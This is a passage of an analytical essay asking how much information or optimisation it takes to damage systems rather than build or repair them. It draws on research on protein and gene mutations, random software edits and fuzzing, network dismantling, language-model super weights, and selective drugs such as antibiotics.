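Some order needs no controller. A marble stays near the bottom of a bowl, and the trapped particle keeps to its natural variance of 1 without anyone observing it. Leighton and colleagues' bound applies only when the function requires a smaller variance than that. Whether the trap's pull needs information depends on where the line between system and controller is drawn. The trap pulls harder the further the particle strays, as a controller might, but the pull needs no information in their accounting because they count the trap as part of the system.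 An engineer who supplied the same pull with a sensor and a motor would need information to do so.

A bigger difficulty is that people can often create order without first observing the system. Touchette and Lloyd point out that their one-bit controller needs a sensor only because flipping never merges two states. An action that sends both 0 and 1 to 0 works without a sensor. They call such actions *dissipative*, and everyday repairs often use them. A mechanic with the manual can set each of a machine's 100 parts correctly without checking its previous setting. This removes all 332 bits of uncertainty, so ΔH_open is 332 bits and, under the theorem, the mechanic needs no information from observation.

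The mechanic uses information about which arrangement works, but I(X;C) counts only information about the machine's present state. The theorem doesn't cover the discoveries needed to write the manual, which are what people usually have in mind when they say that building takes more search than breaking. It therefore supports a claim about upkeep with limited actions much better than it supports a claim about design.

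Dissipative actions do require energy, though the minimum is small. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (Cao and Feito, 2012) reviews Landauer's principle, which states that erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least k_B T ln 2 of energy, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Resetting all 332 bits of the machine would take about 10^−18 joules at the theoretical minimum, far less than the energy needed to turn one real dial.

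Causing disorder also takes energy, sometimes a lot, even when it requires no information. To hold the particle's variance at 5, the controller has to keep shaking the particle at random, four times as strongly as heat does. Leighton and colleagues mostly leave energy out of their analysis, and their model gives the controller direct access to the particle. Someone could shake a bridge apart without knowing where any of its bolts are, but would still need a powerful enough machine and enough time to use it before anyone intervened.

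## What random changes do to proteins, genomes and programs

The argument's second step is that poorly informed changes usually cause damage. Experiments can settle this, although counting arrangements could not. Biologists and software engineers take a working system, change it at random and count how often it still works. The share of changes that leave it working is the system's *robustness* to that kind of change.

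### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, and most proteins must fold into a particular shape to work. In 2001 Keefe and Szostak made random chains of 80 amino acids and searched for ones that bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy around cells. According to *The Legend of ATP*, they found four families of binding proteins among 6 × 10^12 sequences. *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins* puts the frequency of ATP-binding proteins at roughly 1 in 10^12, or 40 bits.

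Proteins with easier functions take fewer bits to find. *Molecular Diversity Required for the Formation of Autocatalytic Sets* describes an experiment in which 16 out of 22 million short random chains stuck to a particular antibody, which corresponds to about 20 bits. Gentler rinsing would have kept weaker binders and raised the share. *The Origins and Functions of De Novo Genes* gives a general range of 1 in 10^6 to 1 in 10^12 for a random protein's chance of binding one chosen target, and adds that its chance of binding something in a cell should be much higher.

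Estimates for enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, are far lower. An enzyme has to hold other molecules in a precisely shaped site and act on them there, and *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins* maintains that no library of random sequences has ever produced one that meets such tight constraints. That failure sets only a weak limit on how rare enzymes are, because the largest libraries hold about 10^13 sequences, according to *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein*. They can't be expected to turn up anything much rarer than one in 10^13, or 43 bits, so lower estimates have to come from calculation.

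A rough calculation shows how low estimates of the share of working proteins can go. β-lactamase is an enzyme that protects bacteria from penicillin and similar drugs, and its gene codes for 286 amino acids. *Random Field Model Reveals Structure of the Protein Recombinational Landscape* gives a probability of 0.54 that one random change preserves the enzyme's function. If every further change reduced the working share by the same factor until no original amino acid was left, the share would be 0.54^286, or about 1 in 10^77, which is 254 bits. But the calculation extends a result from a handful of changes to hundreds. Because it starts from one known enzyme, it also leaves out any quite different proteins that could do the same job, whereas Keefe and Szostak's search would have found any protein that bound the target, whatever its shape.

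Breaking a protein takes very little optimisation compared with building one. A random amino acid replacement inactivates a human DNA-repair enzyme about 34% of the time, according to *Protein Evolution via Amino Acid and Codon Elimination*. The experimenters estimated the effect of a single change from three collections of about 100,000 mutants, which averaged 2.2, 4.6 and 6.2 random changes per protein. At that rate, inactivating the enzyme with one replacement takes about 1.6 bits of optimisation (−log₂ 0.34).

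Other proteins vary a good deal in how many single changes they tolerate. *Thermodynamic Prediction of Protein Neutrality* (Bloom, Silberg and colleagues, 2004) cites experiments in which 84% of single changes left T4 lysozyme, an enzyme from a virus, working, against 65% for the lac repressor, a bacterial protein that switches genes off. BioNumbers' *Fraction of amino acid substitutions that lead to protein inactivation* puts the harmful share at 20% to 65%. The damage is also spread unevenly along the chain. *Deep mutational scanning of essential bacterial proteins can guide antibiotic development* reports that in three proteins that bacteria cannot live without, about half of the positions tolerated all the other amino acids or all but one.

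Building an ATP binder takes 40 bits starting from a random chain, while breaking a protein that already works takes about 1.6. Because the starting points differ, it is fairer to compare breaking a protein with repairing one. Suppose a protein of 80 amino acids has stopped working because one of them is wrong. One of the 1,520 possible single replacements restores the original, so a blind repair takes at most 10.6 bits. It may take fewer, because some changes elsewhere in the chain compensate by stabilising the whole protein. The gap between breaking and repairing is therefore at most 9 bits, compared with 38 between breaking and building.

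Read literally, the second step is false for the DNA repair enzyme, because a single random change usually does not disable it. But someone who can try again on fresh copies will probably disable one by the third attempt.

### Genes and viruses

An organism can often survive without one of its proteins. A group of laboratories replaced each predicted gene of baker's yeast, one at a time, with a marker for antibiotic resistance. *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast* reports that about 1,000 of the genes were essential and that the yeast could live without about 5,000. *From sequence to function* gives 1,033 essential genes for a standard laboratory strain, which is 17% of some 6,000. Finding a deletion that kills yeast therefore takes only about 2.5 bits of optimisation, even though deleting a gene is a much larger change than swapping one amino acid.

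These experiments took place under good growing conditions. Zhang and Ren (2015) point out in *Why are essential genes essential?* that some genes are essential only in particular conditions, so a deletion that is harmless in a warm flask of nutrients can be fatal elsewhere.

Viruses have small genomes, so it is practical to change one letter of the genetic code and check that the rest is unchanged. Domingo-Calap, Cuevas and Sanjuán (2009), in *The Fitness Effects of Random Mutations in Single-Stranded DNA and RNA Bacteriophages*, tested such changes in two viruses that infect bacteria. Of 45 random changes to ΦX174, 20% were lethal, and the rest reduced fitness by 13% on average. Of 42 changes to Qβ, 29% were lethal, and the rest reduced it by 10% on average. With so few mutants, the difference between the two viruses could be chance. Visher, Whitefield and colleagues (2016), in *The Mutational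 Robustness of Influenza A Virus*, made 128 influenza viruses with one mutation each, and counted a mutation as lethal only after three failed attempts to produce live virus. In one set of these mutations, 31.6% were lethal.

Earlier work on vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects animals, found the same general pattern. *Variation in RNA Virus Mutation Rates across Host Cells* summarises the pattern as a group of lethal changes plus a range of milder ones, with small losses of fitness more common than large ones.

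### Random edits to programs

Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, tested software's reputation for brittleness by making random edits to 22 programs, which had more than 150,000 lines of code and 23,151 tests between them. Each edit copied, deleted or swapped pieces of a program, either in the source code that programmers write or in the assembly code that a compiler makes from it. They edited only code that at least one test ran, since edits anywhere else would have passed automatically. They made at least 200 variants of each program with each kind of edit, and called a variant *neutral* if it compiled and passed every test.

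Across all the programs, 36.8% of the variants were neutral, and the share was at least 21.2% in every program. Schulte and colleagues present this as surprising robustness, and it is surprising if you expected nearly every edit to break the program. The other 63% of variants failed, so breaking a program with one random edit takes about 0.7 bits of optimisation, and the second step holds as stated for software.

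The same work allows an estimate for repair. The experimenters planted five bugs in each of 11 programs, generated 5,000 neutral variants of each program without regard to the bugs, and then ran held-back tests. Of the 55,000 variants, 207 had lost a planted bug. Only about a third of random source edits are neutral, so roughly one random edit in 800 fixed a planted bug, which is between 9 and 10 bits. The repair rate varied widely between programs. One web server accounted for 73 of the repairs, three programs had none, and 43 of the 55 bugs were never fixed. The gap between repairing and breaking is again about 9 bits, but the match with proteins is probably a coincidence, since the figure for repair depends on the size of the program and how many bugs it has.

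### Passing the tests is not the same as being undamaged

Some neutral variants may be broken in ways that the tests missed. When Schulte and colleagues tested a simple sorting program only for whether it ran without crashing, its robustness rose to 84.8%. Some of the real test suites also covered little of the code. The one for the image program ImageMagick ran 0.8% of the program's statements.

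Schulte and colleagues compared the robustness of programs whose tests differed in quality. It averaged 26.7% for four small sorting programs whose tests covered every instruction, 29.8% for four programs that testing researchers had studied for years, and 43.7% for ordinary software. They also checked 35 neutral variants of one sorting program by hand, and all 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing between the numbers, ten altered internal variables to no effect, and most of the others did some unnecessary work. This is good evidence that harmless edits are common in short programs. The evidence is much weaker for large programs, because nobody checked their variants by hand, and undetected damage could well account for some of the roughly 14 extra points for ordinary software.

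A more recent case shows how much a large test suite can miss. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had AI agents write new versions of ten standard Linux programs from the manuals. The new version of make, a program that assembles software from its source files, passed all the tests the agents had written and more than 20 rounds of review, but it could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers found the gaps when they used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other pieces of software, and filling them took about another week. The agents had derived the tests from the same manual as the program, so this test suite was a weaker check than one developed over years of use.

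The dispute is partly about the threshold for damage. If an edited program counts as undamaged only when it computes exactly what the original did, robustness is much lower. Schulte and colleagues collected four earlier counts, made with different kinds of edits, in which about 6% to 10% of edited programs met this standard. By that measure, about 90% to 94% of random edits do damage. But the standard is too strict, because it counts a sorting program as damaged even if the edit only makes it print an extra space.

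In biology too, a change can do harm without being lethal. Yeast can live without most of its genes, yet *From beer to breadboards* reports that every deletion had a measurable effect on fitness. The surviving mutants of the virus Qβ were 10% less fit. If such losses multiply, ten of them leave a virus with about 35% of its original fitness, although none of the ten is lethal on its own. Longer experiments also reveal more harm. When researchers let random changes build up in a protein over many generations while selecting for its function, they classed 67% of all possible replacements as clearly harmful, about twice the share that inactivated the DNA repair enzyme.

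### Random input

Random input can crash a program without changing its code. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) began the work in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* after rain on a telephone line added stray characters to commands one of them was typing, and the programs receiving them crashed. They sent streams of random characters to 88 utilities, the small standard programs of the Unix operating system, on seven versions of Unix. On the six versions they tested at length, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung.

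Three decades later, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021) repeated the exercise in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, using updated versions of the same simple tools. They found failures in 9 of 74 utilities on Linux (12%), 12 of 76 on macOS (16%) and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD (19%). The rates had risen since their earlier tests, from 9% on Linux and 7% on macOS, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Classic Fuzz Command Line*. Random testing had become routine in the industry by then, and the researchers had expected such flaws to be rare. The sets of utilities differed between tests, so the rise may not mean that any particular program got worse.

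These percentages are not directly comparable with those for proteins and edits, because a utility counts as a failure if any of its many random inputs stops it. The chance that a single input does so may be tiny. Shafique and colleagues used 4,280 random test cases, so a utility that failed on just one of them would count as a failure, although breaking it with one random input would take 12 bits. A computer can still find such an input easily, because it can run thousands of tests unattended. The damage is also slight, because a crashed utility works again when someone restarts it, and the crash gives nobody control of the program.

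Shafique and colleagues also ran AFL++, a testing program that does a very simple search. It records which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new parts and alters them further. Across the human-written and AI-written versions together, purely random input exposed 11 distinct failures and AFL++ exposed 17, with four found by both. The search helped, but random input alone found nearly half of the 24 failures. The human-written versions had 19 of them and the AI-written versions had five.

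### Why so many changes do no harm

Often a change does no harm because there are many ways to do the same job. For example, a standard sorting method splits a list in two and sorts each part. Swapping the instructions that sort the two parts changes how the program runs but not what it produces. Similarly, *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* estimates that about 1 in 10^12 or 10^13 random RNA sequences can drive certain reactions, far more than if only one sequence could do each job, because many sequences fold into the shape that matters.

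Redundancy also helps cells survive the loss of genes, though biologists disagree about how much. Zhang and Ren describe yeast genes that look dispensable only because another gene or pathway can take over, so that losing both is fatal. *From beer to breadboards* cites the deletion experiments as evidence against treating duplicate genes as spares, since losing either copy does some harm. Both accounts can be right if a duplicate is a partial backup that keeps the cell alive without fully replacing the lost gene.

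Some systems repair faults or work around them while running. The human enzyme that biologists mutated to get the 34% figure helps repair damaged DNA. Schulte and colleagues describe a software technique that ignores invalid attempts to read or write memory, or redirects them to a valid address, so a web server can keep running after an error that would otherwise stop it.

The reason engineered things tolerate so many random changes is less clear. Schulte and colleagues suggest that software has been through something like natural selection, because the programs and habits in use today are the ones that survived decades of hurried edits and accidents. That may be part of the answer, but such a history can hardly have shaped their small sorting programs much, and these still tolerate more than a quarter of random edits.

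### How tolerance runs out

Even a robust system fails if the changes keep coming. If a share r of single changes leaves the system working, and each change carries the same risk whatever happened before, then:

share still working after n random changes ≈ r^n

The table applies this formula to the measured figures. Its last two columns are calculations, not experimental results.

| System | Share surviving one change | Bits to break it with one change | Share surviving five | Changes for a 99% chance of damage |
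|---|---|---|---|---|
| T4 lysozyme | 84% | 2.6 | 42% | 27 |
| Virus Qβ | 71% | 1.8 | 18% | 14 |
| Human DNA repair enzyme | 66% | 1.6 | 13% | 12 |
| β-lactamase | 54% | 1.1 | 5% | 8 |
| Average program in Schulte and colleagues | 37% | 0.7 | 0.7% | 5 |

The differences in robustness hardly matter when a process can make a few dozen changes and the failure of any part is enough. Such a process requires no knowledge of the system and no feedback from unsuccessful attempts.

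Real changes do not all carry the same risk, however. Bloom and colleagues explain why for proteins. A protein works only if its folded shape is stable enough, and most proteins have more stability than they need. Replacing an amino acid usually reduces this surplus, though some replacements add to it. A protein with a large surplus can therefore tolerate the first few changes. Once the surplus is gone, each further change ruins roughly the same share of the proteins that still work, and the decline follows the formula.

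Researchers compared how well ordinary β-lactamase and a more heat-resistant variant tolerate random mutations. They copied the genes in five rounds of an error-prone process, put the copies into bacteria and counted how many bacteria grew in the antibiotic ampicillin. Relative to unmutated controls, 78% of the ordinary enzymes and 92% of the heat-resistant ones still worked after an average of 0.9 amino acid changes, but only 17% and 27% did after an average of 4.5. Measuring only the first change to the heat-resistant enzyme would overestimate how many changes it could tolerate.

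Backups cause a much larger error of the same kind. The imaginary machine with 50 pairs of parts survives the loss of any single part, so its r is 1 and the formula predicts that it will survive any number of losses, but it is more likely than not to have stopped by the 12th random removal. Deleting yeast genes only one at a time would be misleading in the same way for the genes that cover for each other.

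Changes can also do less harm than the formula predicts if they carry information about what works. When the replacements in β-lactamase come from a related working enzyme, each preserves function with probability 0.79, compared with 0.54 for random replacements. The share of variants that work also can't keep falling as these replacements accumulate, because enough of them turn one working enzyme into the other.

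Discarding failures along the way makes the greatest difference. Schulte and colleagues randomly edited a sorting program of 175 assembly instructions, kept 100 variants that passed the tests, and repeated the process on those until every variant was 250 edits from the original. In their main experiment, about 26% of single edits to this program's assembly code were neutral. By the formula, 250 such edits made at once would leave it working about once in 10^146 attempts. Because the experimenters tested after each edit and discarded failures, they needed only about four attempts per successful edit at first. They needed fewer later because the surviving variants became more robust, even when the experimenters kept them from growing longer.

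## What knowing where to strike adds

An attacker who knows which parts of a system matter should be able to damage it with fewer changes than it would take with random mutations or program edits, but the attacker must first get that knowledge. Networks suit this comparison well, because researchers can remove the same number of parts from the same network, either at random or by targeting the important ones, and measure what remains.

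A network consists of *nodes*, such as computers or people, and *links* that join pairs of nodes. A *hub* is a node with far more links than most. Researchers usually judge whether a network works by its *largest connected cluster*, the largest set of nodes in which any node can reach any other along the links. Once that cluster shrinks to a small share of the network, most pairs of nodes have no path between them.

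### Random and aimed removal

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two model networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the *homogeneous* network, every pair of nodes had the same chance of being linked, so most nodes had close to the average of four links. The other network grew one node at a time, and new nodes tended to link to nodes that already had many links. This produced a few large hubs among thousands of nodes with two or three links. Such networks are *scale-free*, meaning the number of nodes with k links falls off as a power of k.

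They then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the best-connected. After random removal of 5% of the nodes, the average path between the remaining nodes in the hub-dominated network was as short as before. As random removal continued, single nodes dropped off the network's edge and the main cluster slowly shrank, without a sharp breakup. Removing the hubs first doubled the average path once 5% of the nodes were gone, and the network fell apart at about 18%. The homogeneous network lasted until about 28% under the same targeted removal.

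Albert and colleagues also give 28% for random removal of nodes from the homogeneous network, and conclude that targeting makes little difference there. That conflicts with percolation theory, the mathematics of how networks break up. If links are placed at random and each node has k of them on average, a node at the end of a link leads on to about k others. Randomly removing a share f of the nodes leaves about k(1 − f) of those, and a large cluster survives only while that number is above 1. With four links per node, the network should therefore hold together until 75% of its nodes have been removed at random, so targeting helps a great deal even against a network without hubs.

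The same reasoning explains why random removal hardly damages the hub-dominated network. A link is much more likely to end at a hub than at any given small node, so following links leads to many more nodes than the average of four suggests. Nearly all the nodes have to be removed before the number of onward links falls below 1.

The experimenters then tested a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes and 12,200 links. Each node was an *autonomous system*, a whole network controlled by one organisation, such as an internet provider. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random did not change the average path length between nodes. The failure rate of internet routers at the time was about 0.33%. Removing the best-connected 2.5% of nodes more than tripled the average path length, and removing around 3% broke the network into fragments.

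For a network like this one, the argument's second step is false as long as the damage is small. A change made with little knowledge of the network usually removes a minor node, and the rest keep working. Someone with no knowledge of the network can still break it, but only by removing most of it.

### What the map is worth

Three per cent of 6,209 nodes is 186. The information needed to name exactly those 186 without any help is:

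log₂ (number of ways to choose 186 nodes from 6,209) ≈ 1,200 bits

This is an upper limit on the optimisation power needed to break the network with 186 removals, because other sets of 186, which nobody has counted, would presumably break it too.

An attacker with the map has to supply almost none of those 1,200 bits. The rule "remove the best-connected first" fits in one line, and a computer can apply it to a network of this size almost instantly. The 1,200 bits come from the map, which contains far more information than the rule uses. Listing all 12,200 links without exploiting any pattern in them takes about 147,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes.

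Most of the effort in aimed damage therefore goes into learning the map, and that effort varies enormously. Albert and colleagues only had to download an internet map that a research laboratory had collected and published. They had no complete map of the World Wide Web, which then had more than 800 million pages, so they worked with a sample of 325,729. The sample broke up when they removed the 6.7% of pages with the most outgoing links, but anyone who wanted to do the same to the whole web would first have had to explore it. Defenders can also hide a map or change it.

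A full map isn't always necessary, though. In the hub-dominated model, somebody who can see only a node's immediate neighbours can aim better than chance by picking a node at random and moving to one of its neighbours. This works because a node picked at random has four links on average, while a node at the end of a randomly chosen link has around ten. A doctor with too little vaccine could do the same by asking random people to name an acquaintance and vaccinating the acquaintance. A low-capability optimiser could use this method, but it would need many more removals than somebody with the complete ranking.

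Knowing where to strike helps an attacker most when they can make only a few strikes. If they can easily remove parts of the system and nobody intervenes, they can succeed without that knowledge.

### Finding the smallest set

Removing the best-connected nodes first is rarely the best possible plan. Two hubs may serve the same region, for example, so removing the second achieves little. *Network dismantling* is the problem of finding the smallest set of nodes whose removal leaves no cluster above a chosen size. Braunstein, Dall'Asta and colleagues (2016), in *Network dismantling*, prove that deciding whether any set of a given size would do this is NP-complete, like the earlier problem of satisfying a logical formula. Finding the smallest set is at least as hard, so it is *NP-hard*.

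Ahluwalia and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *Collective-Influence-Guided Feedback-Vertex-Set Selection for Network Dismantling*, explain the difficulty using the strictest version of the problem, in which no surviving cluster may contain more than one node. No link can then survive, so the removed set must include at least one end of every link. Finding the smallest such set is a well-known hard problem.

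Finding a set that is nearly the smallest is much easier. Braunstein and colleagues start by removing nodes until the network contains no loops, because a network without loops can be broken up by removing few nodes. Removing at most one node in every 1,001 is enough to leave no piece larger than 1,000 nodes. They then put back any removed nodes whose return barely reconnects the network. On a random network of 78,125 nodes with 3.5 links each on average, their method removed 17.8% of the nodes, against an estimated minimum of 17.5%. The best earlier method needed 20.2%. By the formula above, random removal would need about 71%.

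Braunstein and colleagues ran the method 1,000 times on one network, varying only how it broke ties, and got 1,000 different sets of almost the same size. On average, any two sets shared 82% of their nodes. They then tried removing the nodes that appeared most often across all 1,000 sets. If each node contributed separately, this should have produced an even smaller set. Instead, this approach required removing 20.1% of the nodes. A good set works only as a whole, because the value of removing one node depends on which others are gone.

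The difficulty of finding the perfect attack protects the network very little. The penalty for ignoring how the nodes work together was 2.3 percentage points. Many different sets of nodes do almost equally well, so an attacker doesn't have to hit one particular set.

### How much extra search buys

In *NetBreaker*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) ran 30 dismantling methods on 185 networks of 14 to 1.69 million nodes. They counted how many nodes each method had to remove before the largest cluster held at most 10% of the original network. The table gives medians over the networks that each method finished.

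| Method | How it chooses nodes | Share removed | Networks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | 77.3% | 100% |
| Static degree | Counts links once and removes the best-connected first | 20.0% | 100% |
| Adaptive degree | Recounts links after each removal | 16.1% | 100% |
| FINDER | Uses a neural network trained to pick nodes | 15.3% | 100% |
| CoreHD | Repeatedly trims loose ends, then removes the best-connected node left | 10.7% | 100% |
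| BPD | Estimates from messages passed between neighbours which nodes to remove | 10.7% | 98.4% |
| Ensemble-GNDR | Splits the network into parts, then restores unnecessary removals | 9.9% | 63.8% |

Counting links once reduces the share from 77.3% to 20.0%, by far the largest drop in the table. Recounting after every removal lowers it by another 4 points, and CoreHD lowers it by about 5 more. Ensemble-GNDR has the lowest figure, but it failed on more than a third of the networks, so part of its lead may come from skipping the difficult ones.

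The later gains are small in percentage points but not in proportion. CoreHD removes little more than half as many nodes as the static count does. That difference could decide whether an attack is possible for someone who can make only a few strikes. Still, the improvement takes little effort, since CoreHD is a short procedure and both it and BPD had median running times under two seconds.

More computation did not reliably help. One method, based on a large language model, took a median of 4,676 seconds, finished 54.6% of the networks and removed 19.5% of the nodes. Another learned method, CNT, removed 77.1%, hardly better than choosing at random. Ahluwalia and Mukhopadhyay note that the margins between good methods are usually a percentage point or two. On one set of random networks, their own method removed 19.1% and CoreHD removed 19.3%, a difference well within the variation between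 networks.

These results favour the claim about weak optimisers, because most of the benefit of choosing targets comes from a rule that hardly counts as intelligent. One large reservation is that Yang and colleagues gave every method except the random one a complete and accurate map, and the running times do not include the work of obtaining it.

The choice of method also depends on what counts as damage. CoreHD and BPD rank near the top for reaching the 10% target with few removals, but poorly when damage is measured by the average number of node pairs still connected during the removals. An attacker who expects to be stopped halfway might prefer a different order of removal.

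### Connection is not the same as service

Critics of this research have questioned both the maps and the measure of damage. Many real networks are not scale-free. In some power grids, for instance, the number of nodes with k links falls exponentially as k increases, so there are no giant hubs. Links cost money and each node has room for only a limited number, which restricts how large hubs can grow.

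This objection weakens the original model more than the general comparison. Across Yang and colleagues' 185 networks, the gap between random removal and simple targeted removal is large whether or not the links follow a power law. But the objection is a good reason not to treat the 3% threshold as typical. The median network in their collection broke up after 20% was removed under the same simple rule, although the two studies define a break-up slightly differently.

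*The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (Doyle, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) shows that two networks whose nodes have the same numbers of links can still be arranged quite differently. A router has a limited total capacity, which it can divide among many slow connections or a few fast ones. Engineers therefore put routers with many connections at the edge, where they serve individual customers, and routers with a few fast connections in the core. Removing a hub from such a network cuts off that hub's own customers but leaves the core running. An attacker following a rule that works on a diagram of links could therefore target the wrong machines.

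The internet map that broke apart when 3% of its nodes were removed can't be used to rebut this criticism, because each node is an organisation's entire network. Removing one means disabling every router the organisation owns, possibly thousands at once. The 186 removals are therefore not simple acts of sabotage, and the map doesn't show how difficult each would be.

Connectivity can also be a poor guide to whether people receive the service. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated failures and attacks on models of parts of a North American power grid. They measured damage by the size of the blackout in a model of cascading failure and by two measures based only on the pattern of links. Targeted attacks did more damage than random failures by all three measures. But which attack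 did the most damage depended on the measure, and the link-based measures correlated only mildly with blackout size in individual simulations.

So aiming still helps under a more realistic measure, but an attacker can no longer be confident of knowing where to aim. Electricity follows physical laws that the diagram leaves out, and a line that looks minor may be carrying a heavy load. An attacker would need to know the capacities and current flows as well as the links, so the map required is larger than 18 kilobytes.

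### One weight in seven billion

Researchers can measure a language model's function directly by testing its answers. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called *weights*, which are set during training. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that changing a single weight can ruin a model. When they set one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero, the model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%, roughly what guessing achieves, and it produced gibberish when asked to write. When they kept this *super weight* and instead zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

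Naming one weight out of 7 billion takes about 33 bits. Somebody testing weights one at a time might need billions of tests, but Yu and colleagues found the super weight by running the model once on a single prompt. The super weight multiplies an already large internal value into an enormous one, and they could identify the weight from the position of that spike. As with the internet map, the bits are much easier to get for someone who can look inside the system.

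Their experiment also selected the 7,000 other weights, for their large size, so it doesn't quite compare aimed with random damage. Random weights are mostly much smaller, so zeroing 7,000 of them would probably do even less damage, and would have a one-in-a-million chance of including the super weight. Other researchers have removed 30% to 50% of a model's weights without retraining it or causing a collapse, but they also chose which weights to remove, starting with the smallest.

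Later work confirms the effect but leaves its extent uncertain. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed one to six weights in each of five models, at positions that Yu and colleagues had published. All five models became far worse at predicting text. OLMo-7B was less impaired on multiple-choice questions, where its accuracy fell from 73% to 61%.

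Zeroing the two largest weights in each of five further models had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues take this as evidence that super weights are not universal. The evidence is weak, because the super weight in Llama-7B isn't the largest weight either, and they did not try the spike method on those five models. The test does show that a plausible rule for where to strike can be worthless, since removing the largest works tolerably for hubs but not at all for these weights.

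In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used a more general rule, multiplying each weight by its gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight would affect the model's error. Zeroing about 1,500 weights for which this product was extreme reduced the scores of a Llama model with 3 billion weights to close to zero on most of their tests of coding, mathematics and common sense. Zeroing the same number chosen by weight alone or by gradient alone did far less damage. Identifying those 1,500 weights without other information would take about 34,000 bits, but anyone with the model and suitable test questions can calculate which they are.

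Knowing about super weights usually adds little to an attacker's ability to destroy a model, because somebody who can change one chosen weight in a file can usually overwrite the whole file with zeros. The owner can also restore the model from a copy, and may be able to repair it without one. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* reports that a small trained patch recovered around 93% of the performance that OLMo-1B lost when its super weight was removed. The finding matters more for accidents, because a model that can tolerate an error in almost any one of its weights may still have a few where a single error is ruinous.

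Training meant to improve a model can also do this kind of damage. Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 of OLMo-1B's largest weights on multiple-choice science questions. The model's error on the training questions fell, but its accuracy on new questions dropped from 61% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised accuracy to 64%. The gap is wide, but the experiment with random weights was run only once.

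## Damage that must hit one thing and spare the rest

Household bleach kills almost any cell it touches, and people who say that destruction is easy are usually thinking of this kind of damage. An antibiotic has to kill bacteria without killing the patient, and a cancer drug has to kill some of the patient's own cells while leaving enough of the others working. Both drugs do *selective damage*, which must hit a particular thing or produce a particular effect and spare the rest.

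The argument's second step fails for selective damage, because most poorly informed changes either miss the target or ruin other things along with it.

### How each condition adds bits

Suppose someone picks an action at random from a list. The optimisation needed for selective damage is then a sum:

bits = −log₂ P(hits the target) − log₂ P(has the right effect, given a hit) − log₂ P(spares the rest, given both)

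No term can be negative, so an extra condition never makes the task easier. For example, in the machine with 50 pairs of parts, having to destroy the brakes rather than just any pair added 5.6 bits.

The last term can be large because whatever harms one thing tends to harm similar things. If a quarter of all chemicals killed bacteria, a quarter killed human cells, and the two properties were unrelated, three chemicals in 16 would kill bacteria and spare human cells, and finding one would take only 2.4 bits. But all cells share much of their chemistry, so a chemical that kills one kind will often kill the other, and chemicals that kill bacteria but spare human cells are much rarer than three in 16.

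### Poisons that spare the patient

Antibiotics work by exploiting differences between bacteria and human cells. Penicillin, for example, interferes with how bacteria build their cell walls, which human cells don't have. Cancer drugs have fewer such differences to exploit, because a tumour grows from the patient's own cells.

Some of the differences between bacterial and human cells also hinder the drug. *Using Fragment-Based Approaches to Discover New Antibiotics* explains that an antibiotic has to get through membranes unlike those of human cells, then act before the bacterium breaks it down or pumps it out. Each barrier further constrains the molecule, which must also have low toxicity.

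Laboratories learned how much these conditions matter by screening large collections of chemicals for only one of them, the ability to bind to a particular bacterial protein. According to *Integrating bacterial molecular genetics with chemical biology for renewed antibacterial drug discovery*, two decades of this work produced no clinical antibacterial candidates. Chemicals that bound tightly to a protein in a test tube were hard to turn into drugs that worked on whole bacteria.

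*Antibacterial Drug Discovery* reports that regulators have approved only 5% to 7% of the antibiotic candidates discovered since the 1920s. Getting from a candidate to a medicine therefore takes about 4 bits of optimisation, in addition to those needed to find the candidate. Even 5% may be too high, since most approved antibiotics are modified versions of earlier ones. But toxicity is probably not the only reason candidates fail. *High-Throughput Screening of Natural Product and Synthetic Molecule Libraries* points out that antibiotics are a poor investment because patients take them for only a short time. *Fighting the invader* reports that regulators approved only 13 new antibiotics between 2017 and 2023.

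Finding one new natural antibiotic now means screening about 10 million bacterial species, which corresponds to 23 bits. But much of that screening is needed to find an antibiotic that is new, rather than one that is selective, because researchers found the common natural antibiotics decades ago and keep finding them again.

Computers have greatly reduced the laboratory work. *Revolutionizing microbial treasure troves* describes a project in which researchers used a neural network to screen 107 million molecules, tested 23 of them and found eight new antibacterials. In *Transfer learning enables discovery of sub-micromolar antibacterials for ESKAPE pathogens*, researchers used another network to screen more than a billion compounds and selected 156 for testing, of which 54% acted against the bacterium *E. coli*. Of 18 that worked against a broad range of bacteria, 15 showed little toxicity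 to cells and did not burst red blood cells.

On those last numbers, sparing human cells took only about 0.3 bits, which seems to contradict the idea that sparing them is the difficult part. But a network trained on earlier drug research had already selected the 18, and a dish of cells is a much easier test than a patient. The network had the same kind of advantage as an attacker with a map of the internet, because other people had already done much of the searching.

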